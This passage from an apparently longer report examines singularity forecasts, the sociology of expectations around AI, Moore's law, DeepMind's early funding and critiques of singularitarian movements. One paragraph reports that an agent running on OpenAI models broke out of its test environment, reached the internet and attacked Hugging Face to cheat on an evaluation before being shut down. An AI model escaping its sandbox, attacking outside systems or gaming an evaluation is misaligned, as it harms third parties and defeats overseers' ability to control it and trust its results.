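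If AI agents start to replace workers on a large scale, the first clear sign may be a change in how income is divided between labour and capital. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that a falling labour share would be the surest marker of their adoption. This is equivalent to Nordhaus's rising capital share. Kurzweil too concedes, in a 2024 book quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*, that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, and he calls this one of the great economic mysteries of the decade.

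### Altman's gentle version

Thirteen months before his podcast remark, Altman made a more careful case in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. It begins by declaring that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. He then turns to two much milder predictions, which would be difficult to prove wrong together: people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, but in other important ways the decade will probably be unlike any before it.

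Altman said that agents doing real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots doing tasks in the physical world might follow in 2027. The 2026 forecast was a good one, given what AI has since done in mathematics. He gave no figure for economic growth. He said that AI already helped to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and that progress would obviously be very different if researchers could do ten years' work in one. He also reported that scientists described themselves as two or three times more productive with AI, but he cited no study, and people are not always good judges of their own productivity.

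Altman describes the singularity as one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But such a curve has no event horizon, so his claim that humanity is past one applies Vinge's dramatic image to Kurzweil's gradual process.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as closer to sales pitches than serious thought, and takes the essay's message to be that AI is all upside. This is a little unfair, because Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and says that engineers still have to work out how to align AI systems with what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more serious complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that the essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it will not be. A smooth curve of progress can still lead to a terrible outcome,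 and Altman's evidence that people adapt to new technology comes from technologies that could not act on their own.

Altman made his podcast remark in July 2026, just after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity because the AI had not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself. It was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

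Jackson's answer is reassuring about this incident, but independence is an odd test for a singularity, because Good's machine could set off an intelligence explosion while designing whatever its owners asked for. Altman's version, by contrast, is too easy to confirm. As Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, if the change happens gradually while life goes on as normal, people can treat every new ability as another sign that it has begun.

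### Four releases in a week

Diamandis's evidence in July was the number of new models. This is weak evidence because companies decide when to release a model and how many versions to make. They can spread one advance across a large model, a small one and a cheap one, and they often rush a release to respond to a rival's announcement.

Several notable models would sometimes come out in the same week by chance. Suppose ten companies each release one every two months, on unrelated dates. That makes 60 a year, or slightly more than one a week. The chance of at least four in any given week is about 3 per cent, so roughly four years in five would contain at least one such week, even if the models never improved.

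A count of releases also leaves out the best evidence for Diamandis's claim, much of which comes from models that nobody outside the companies can use. In October 2026, as Retraction Watch reported, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them, which would be an extraordinary rate for a human mathematician working on open problems. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it, so nobody can dismiss these results as a clever imitation of thought.

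METR also estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen more steeply. If the singularity means Good's intelligence explosion, this evidence matters much more than GDP, because the loop of AI improving AI begins inside AI companies and could run for some time before it affected the wider economy. Musk told the Summit that people were gradually leaving the loop at AI companies, and that it would be fully automated by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. He may be right, but a company that still depends on its researchers has not completed the loop, even if they work twice as fast.

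The best evidence of the models' remaining limitations is Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if they are supposed to improve themselves.

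These tasks come from one research organisation, and the same models might do better in an office with more routine work. But the tasks show why a system that can prove a famous theorem may still have a small effect on the economy. A computer can check a proof, but someone at Epoch AI has to read a report and decide whether it is any good. Most AI work in 2026 still needs a person, and Nordhaus's example of an aeroplane shows why that matters. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit altogether.

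### The rising price of an advance

Research progress is getting harder for humans, and even a machine that could do research alone would face the same problem. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each achieves. It finds that achievement per researcher has fallen sharply across many industries, products and companies, not only in chip making. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this evidence and other studies, and finds the same pattern in most cases.

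AI might supply the extra effort, but a one-off increase would speed up progress only temporarily. The number of researchers needed to double a chip's density rose 18-fold over about 45 years, which means that each doubling needed roughly 14 per cent more work than the one before. As a rough estimate, if AI multiplied the research effort by ten overnight and the effort then stayed at that level, the next doubling would take ten weeks instead of two years. Each one after that would take 14 per cent longer than the last, and after about 18 doublings, or 13 years, the industry would be back to one every two years.

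That would still be wonderful, since the old pace would give only six or seven doublings in 13 years. But it would not be an explosion, because the speedup from a single increase in effort wears off. To keep the faster pace, AI's contribution would have to keep growing, which it might well do if better AI makes still better AI and companies keep buying chips to run it on. The calculation also assumes that chip makers need only research effort, when they also have to build factories, and ten times as many researchers would not get those built ten times faster.

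### Kelly's five assumptions

Kevin Kelly, who had named the Maes-Garreau law ten years earlier, argued in 2017 that the expectation of superhuman AI was closer to a religious belief than a forecast. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) lists five assumptions behind this expectation that he thought had no evidence. AI has changed enough since then that each assumption is worth checking again.

Kelly first disputed the idea that AI is getting smarter exponentially. He could find exponential growth in the resources put into AI but none in the results. Kurzweil had told him that AI improves one level at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more effort. Kelly asked for a measure that doubles at regular intervals, and METR now has one, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. His claim that there was no such evidence is now out of date. But other measures, such as Epoch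 AI's index, rise more linearly, so whether AI is improving exponentially depends partly on the choice of units.

Kelly next disputed the assumption that engineers would build a general-purpose intelligence. He thought that humans do not have one and that machines would not either, because a tool that does everything cannot beat tools made for a single job. This argument has held up poorly. The same kind of model now writes programs, proves theorems and holds conversations, and it has replaced many systems built for one of these tasks. Kelly was right that abilities would be uneven, as Epoch AI's results show.

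He also doubted that anyone could make human intelligence in silicon at a sensible cost, because he expected human-like thought to need something like living tissue, in which case it would be cheaper to have a baby. He may still be right, but useful AI has not required human-like thought. Altman puts the electricity for an average ChatGPT query in 2025 at 0.34 watt-hours, about what a human brain uses in a minute. Long research tasks use far more, but the cost of electricity clearly does not stop machines from giving useful answers.

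There is still no evidence that intelligence can expand without limit, and Kelly's argument that nothing else in the physical world is infinite remains reasonable. But he also asked why humans could not already be at the maximum. In mathematics, at least, they are not, since AI has solved problems that defeated generations of very clever people. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply by the computer scientist Ed Felten of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, had already argued that the missing evidence mattered less than Kelly thought. Superintelligence only has to outperform people, so it could exist even if all five assumptions Kelly disputed were false.

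Felten also rejected Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing if intelligence has many dimensions. He argued that playing centre field in baseball takes several different skills, yet every professional is better than he is at all of them. He expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, which describes the past few years well. There may therefore never be a particular week in which the singularity begins.

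Kelly's last criticism has held up best. It was aimed at "thinkism", his name for the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could quickly solve most of the world's problems by thinking. He wrote that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles, and that cells take time to grow however well someone understands them. Simulations help to choose the most promising experiments, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, so people still have to test the results. AI's greatest successes so far have come in mathematics, where most of the work is thinking. Musk told the Abundance Summit that AI would solve everything anyone could think of, including ageing and back pain. His tenfold economy would also need mines, power stations and billions of robots, which take time to build.

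## How these organisations shape what people expect of AI

Mines, power stations and robot factories need investors as well as time, and people invest according to what they expect. If enough investors believed Musk's forecast that the economy would grow tenfold, their money might bring about some of the growth he predicted. Sociologists study such effects in a field called the sociology of expectations. They examine what people do because of a forecast, rather than whether it is accurate.

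The best-known statement of the approach is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises its argument and applies it to AGI. People who promise a technology attract investment, talented staff and public acceptance, which makes the promise more likely to come true. A promise also creates obligations, and Harro van Lente, a co-author of the 2006 paper, compares it to a tacit contract. Engineers who have accepted money for a promised machine must show progress, and an investor who has praised the machine to clients has a reason to keep paying.

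High expectations do not guarantee that a technology will succeed. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, call the past "littered with failed futures". They studied the plan to transplant animal organs into people, which had raised great hopes but still faced the problem of immune rejection. They also observe that people tend to redefine their past expectations to fit what happened. Kurzweil did something similar when he counted a jacket with many pockets as support for his prediction of computers in clothing.

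### Moore's law as a schedule

The standard example of a self-fulfilling expectation is Moore's law, which Singularity University's lecturers treat as their model for other technologies. Mollick (2006) traces the law to a 1965 article by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel. Moore examined how many components a chip should have to minimise the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon but also makes a flaw that ruins the chip more likely, so the cost per component falls and then rises again. The number of components at which this cost was lowest had been doubling every year. Moore extrapolated from five data points to predict 65,000 components per chip by 1975, which proved quite accurate.

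In 1975 Gordon Moore changed the doubling time in his law from one year to two, and journalists later settled on 18 months. Over a decade, doubling every year gives 32 times as much improvement as doubling every two years. Mollick argues that Moore's law looked so accurate partly because people kept revising it as the industry changed.

Meanwhile chip makers had begun to use Moore's prediction as a production target. Intel depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national, then international, road maps that set out what everyone should develop and by when.

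A shared date is very useful in the chip industry, where many suppliers must be ready at the same time. Suppose a new chip needs nine suppliers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready. All nine will be ready only 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). Raising each supplier's chance to 99 per cent raises the joint chance to 91 per cent. A supplier that trusts the schedule has a good reason to invest on time, and its investment makes the schedule more reliable. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* adds another motive, the fear of falling behind competitors who kept to the schedule.

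The schedule set by Moore's law probably made progress more regular, and perhaps faster, but it cannot explain all of that progress. Kurzweil's chart shows computers improving for decades before Moore described the trend, and Nagy and his colleagues found steady falls in cost in industries that have no famous law, such as chemicals. Belief in the law also could not keep it going indefinitely. *The chips are down for Moore's law* (Nature, 2016) reported that the industry was about to stop pursuing it.

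Moore also helped run a company that could spend its own money on meeting his forecast and buy equipment from suppliers who did the same. Kurzweil and Diamandis lack that advantage, since the organisations that teach about the singularity mostly have to influence how other people spend their money.

### A chess player at Peter Thiel's house

These organisations helped Demis Hassabis found DeepMind. In 2010 Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, wanted to build AGI with two colleagues and needed money. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting, which took place at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, and planned to win Thiel's interest by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed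 to invest £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investors.

Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis first met Thiel at the Singularity Summit and talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him to the house the next day, where Hassabis made his real pitch. Mallaby's account and the newspaper's agree on the chess, the house and roughly the sum, and they may describe different parts of the same weekend. But the newspaper doesn't mention the Summit, so Mallaby is the main source for the claim that they met there. He interviewed Hassabis at length, and Hassabis was a speaker at the Summit that year.

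It is harder to say what would have happened without the Summit. Mallaby thinks Hassabis had no other plan, because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in a product more than a decade away. If so, DeepMind might not have started when it did without the institute's circle. But the circle did not give Hassabis the idea, because he had been set on building AI since his youth. He might also have reached Thiel some other way after a year of preparation.

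Thiel's fund profited greatly from the introduction. According to company records cited in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, the fund held 27 per cent of the shares and Hassabis 21 per cent when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. At the reported price of $600 million, the fund's stake was worth about $164 million.

These connections extend to OpenAI, though each is less certain. Hassabis met Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised. When Musk said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth, Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind. After Google bought DeepMind and Musk quarrelled with Google's Larry Page about the danger, Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015. According to Alton's Spectator article *The end is nigh*,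 Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start it. Musk also had a commercial reason to want his own AI company, having failed to buy DeepMind.

An institute that warned about AI thus helped to finance one of the leading AI companies, and may have encouraged the founding of another. One explanation, from *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), is that talk of existential danger holds people's attention and can give powerful companies a moral reason to build the technology themselves. This fits Musk's story well. But the warnings also had some of their intended effect. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they insisted that Google not use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI.

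### Executives and local partners

Singularity University has a far smaller audience than a popular film, but many people in that audience control large budgets. Partners bring its teaching to countries such as Canada and South Africa. Each partner probably has to find its own speakers, sponsors and customers, which gives more people a stake in the message.

Suppose the head of a bank comes home convinced that AI will transform lending within five years. The bank sets up an AI team, a rival hears about it and does the same, and both ask their suppliers for AI products. The forecast may then come true partly because two banks acted on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that many scenarios of technological change leave out this step. Whether people adopt an invention depends less on its objective merits than on how they interpret it and what they think it would cost or save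 them.

Managers may be especially open to persuasion. Brown and Michael link distance from research to a tendency to play down its uncertainty, and an executive on a five-day course has little contact with research.

The bank is only an illustration. The company's figures show who attended and how satisfied they were, but not what graduates bought or built because of the course. The claim to have "inspired" more than 200,000 leaders is even less informative, since a person can be inspired without changing any decisions. People who pay for the course have probably already begun to take AI seriously, so graduates' later enthusiasm may have little to do with the teaching.

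### Prizes for hopeful films

The organisations' own media can reach people who would never pay for a course. Singularity University has Singularity Hub, and Diamandis discusses AI, energy and longevity every week on the podcast Moonshots with Salim Ismail and the investors and entrepreneurs Dave Blundin and Alex Wissner-Gross. The podcast also carried Musk's talk to the Abundance Summit, so people who had not paid to attend could hear it for free.

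In 2026 Diamandis offered money for optimistic stories. Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters*, addressed to readers of a visual effects magazine, advertised a day of talks and prizes for 1,500 people in Los Angeles on 25 September. Filmmakers had submitted 2,500 three-minute visions of "a future worth living in", and five filmmakers were to present their ideas to judges. The winner would receive a $2.5 million grant to make the film and $100,000 in cash, and the public would be able to invest in the film. A second contest offered $2 million to people who had spent 90 days building an AI business. The invitation gave the total as $5.5 million, but the prizes it itemised came to about $5.1 million.

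The organisers said they were paying for films because most stories show the future falling apart, yet "the future almost always arrives first as a story". Writers described the submarine, the video call and the trip to the moon decades before they became real. Funding films for this reason puts into practice an idea from the sociology of expectations, that what people expect of a technology helps shape how it develops.

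The examples are weak evidence for the claim because the organisers chose stories that came true. Writers have also described time machines and invisible men, which do not exist. Even the submarine is a doubtful example, since Robert Fulton tested one called Nautilus in 1800, about seventy years before Jules Verne's novel made the name famous. Fiction can inspire engineers, but it also borrows from existing inventions, and a list of inventions that appeared in fiction does not show which came first.

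The invitation is good evidence of what the organisers hoped to do, but they wrote it before the event, so it cannot show that any film changed an audience's beliefs. The entrants may already have been optimists, and the prize gave any who weren't a reason to sound optimistic. A studio can also make an appealing film about an unlikely future.

The event also shows how closely these organisations work with AI companies. Google was a partner, and the business contest carried the name of its AI model, Gemini. Google employees helped judge both contests. If attendees left believing that AI would solve the world's problems, Diamandis and Google had probably both contributed to that belief.

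### Abundance at the White House

On 29 September, four days after the date of the Moonshots event, about thirty technology executives met at the White House, and Musk gave a similar message to reporters beside President Trump. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as saying that an "age of abundance" was by far the most likely outcome of advanced AI. He said people would have a "universal high income" instead of a basic one, and everyone would get better medical care than he has now. He expected jobs to change, as they had when digital computers replaced the people who did calculations by hand.

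His listeners could have heard very different forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, spoke of "very real risks" at the same meeting. Kanchwala also cites an estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will expand the economy by only about 1 per cent by 2035. Musk's forecast to the Abundance Summit in March amounts to growth of more than 900 per cent by 2036.

Musk's use of the word "abundance" is weak evidence that Diamandis influenced him, because so many people use it. Diamandis co-wrote a book with that title in 2012 and later used the word for his club and its Summit. Musk did not pick up the phrase at the March summit, because he had already predicted an "age of abundance" in a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister (Gulf News, 2026). He may have taken it from Diamandis years earlier, or from science fiction, where societies without scarcity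 are common. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson gave the word another political meaning in their 2025 book *Abundance*, which is largely about building more homes and infrastructure.

On the same day, Trump also signed an executive order that replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", a term from this field, across the federal government. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the legal definition stays the same. The new name recalls Good's "ultraintelligent machine", but officials may now have to use it for ordinary software such as spam filters, which makes a disputed forecast sound like a description of software that agencies already own.

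Sociologists call a picture of the future a "vanguard vision" when it is put forward by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to decide which futures are possible and desirable. A White House meeting gives that claim unusual weight. The record of the meeting shows what the executives said, but not whether any voter or official changed their mind, or whether the singularity organisations helped choose the words.

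### Other reasons to expect more of AI

People can form high expectations of AI from films about robots, AI companies' announcements and chatbots at work, without ever hearing of a Summit. The companies' leaders have also adopted the Summits' vocabulary. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity". A listener might credit that idea to Google, although Hassabis had spoken at the 2010 Summit.

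Technical results have attracted a lot of money on their own. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered the three $12 million to join it, but they held an auction instead and stopped the bidding at $44 million, as Metz and colleagues recount. The buyers did not need a theory of accelerating returns to see that the network worked. DeepMind was one of the early bidders, however, so money from the Summit's circle played a small part.

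The timing of changes in surveys of AI researchers also suggests that ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves, influenced expectations more than Singularity University's teaching did. The median forecast date in AI Impacts' surveys hardly moved during years when the university was teaching, then became much earlier in the year ChatGPT became famous. However, AI researchers are not the university's main customers, and its lectures may affect executives more.

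None of this evidence isolates the effect of the singularity organisations from that of AI companies, fiction and people's own use of AI. Singularity University could begin to measure its own effect cheaply. When people book a course, it could ask them when they expect human-level AI, and ask again six months after the course. It could put the same questions on the same dates to people booked for a later class. Suppose the median forecast moved from 2045 to 2035 among graduates, and from 2045 to 2037 among those still waiting. The news would then account for eight of the ten years and the course for about two. The comparison would be most reliable if the company assigned people to the two classes at random, because those who choose the earlier date may be keener.

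### Religion, ideology and truth

Several critics think the message spreads because it answers needs that religion used to meet. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has developed the comparison in most detail. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises what he calls "Apocalyptic AI", which he found mainly in the popular books of Hans Moravec and Kurzweil. Both men separate mind from body, as they separate software from hardware, and express frustration that people learn slowly and die. They promise a new world of computation, where people escape death by copying their minds into machines. Geraci traces this structure to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as the Book of Revelation. He also sees a parallel between the thousand-year reign of Jesus and the belief that technology will create a paradise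 on Earth before machines replace biological life.

The comparison fits Kurzweil's hopes of surviving until medicine can keep him alive indefinitely, but it fits a session on what to do back at the office on Monday much less well. In the same symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali criticised Geraci on different grounds, for leaving out race and colonialism.

A forecast can resemble religious prophecy and still be true. In 1939, physicists warned that a single bomb might destroy a city, which sounded like divine punishment, and they were right. Any forecast of enormous change will resemble an apocalypse in some respects, because apocalyptic writers also described enormous change. The resemblance is evidence against a forecast only if false forecasts have it more often than true ones.

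Suppose a listener gives a forecast a 20 per cent chance of being true, then notices that it sounds apocalyptic. If 95 per cent of false forecasts on this scale sound apocalyptic and 90 per cent of true ones do too, the listener should lower the estimate only to 19 per cent. If only 30 per cent of true ones do, the estimate should fall to 7 per cent. Nobody has a good count of how many true or false forecasts sound apocalyptic, so a critic who doubts a forecast for that reason needs to show that a true forecast of the same change would have sounded different.

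Geraci's comparison is more useful for explaining why people believe the forecasts than for judging whether they are true. If a promise of immortality comforts people, many will accept it on thin evidence, so a large following is weak evidence that it is true. That comfort could also explain why believers so readily forgive missed dates. But a computer can check an AI's mathematical proof regardless of what the AI's makers think about immortality. No comparable evidence supports copying a mind into a machine, so a reader can accept Kurzweil's claims about AI's abilities and reject his claims about uploading minds.

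Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made a related complaint in a 2010 New York Times opinion article. He thought a new religion was taking shape within engineering culture. Ideas about the singularity, he wrote, were "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many of the most influential technologists. His claim was based on an insider's impression rather than a survey, but the history of DeepMind and OpenAI since then makes it look perceptive.

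In December 2012 four members of the Singularity Institute visited IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, and Steunebrink (2012) sent colleagues there the institute's description of itself. Directly after a paragraph on the intelligence explosion, the description quotes a sentence from Lanier's warning about influential technologists as a sign of the movement's importance, but it omits his criticism. Hanson had suspected the Summits of using their guests to gain credibility, and the institute used Lanier, an opponent, for the same purpose.

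The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres broadened the attack in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym combines seven movements:

| Movement | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Using technology to improve human beings |
| Extropianism | An early and very optimistic form of transhumanism |
| Singularitarianism | Expecting a singularity and trying to make it go well |
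| Cosmism | Spreading intelligence through space |
| Rationalism | The community around Less Wrong and similar sites |
| Effective altruism | Using evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Giving great weight to the far future |

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, share founders and grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, both those who expect AGI to bring utopia and those who fear extinction treat it as the most important thing in the world. This lets both groups justify costly and unsafe systems, while attention drifts away from present harms such as biased algorithms and environmental damage.

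Members of the movements replied that the label lumps together people who disagree. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine Asterisk, objected to treating them as one monolithic movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he was apparently great friends with the cosmists, though he had never met one. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the thesis a conspiracy theory that combines incompatible beliefs. The philosopher Seth Lazar found it "highly polemical" and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether something is polemical is in the eye of the beholder.

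These organisations had some people in common. Kurzweil sat on the Singularity Institute's board while he was promoting Singularity University, and Thiel gave money to the institute, spoke at its Summits and invested in DeepMind. But the institute and the university had different aims, even though they shared a conference.

The argument from eugenics has the same weakness as the argument from religion. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, were all committed eugenicists, and their methods still work. An idea's origins are a good reason to look for inherited prejudice in it, but they don't prove that the prejudice is there. Gebru and Torres's claim about neglected harms is easier to test. Grant records and company budgets could show whether money for work on extinction came at the expense of work on biased algorithms, or whether funding for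 both grew together.
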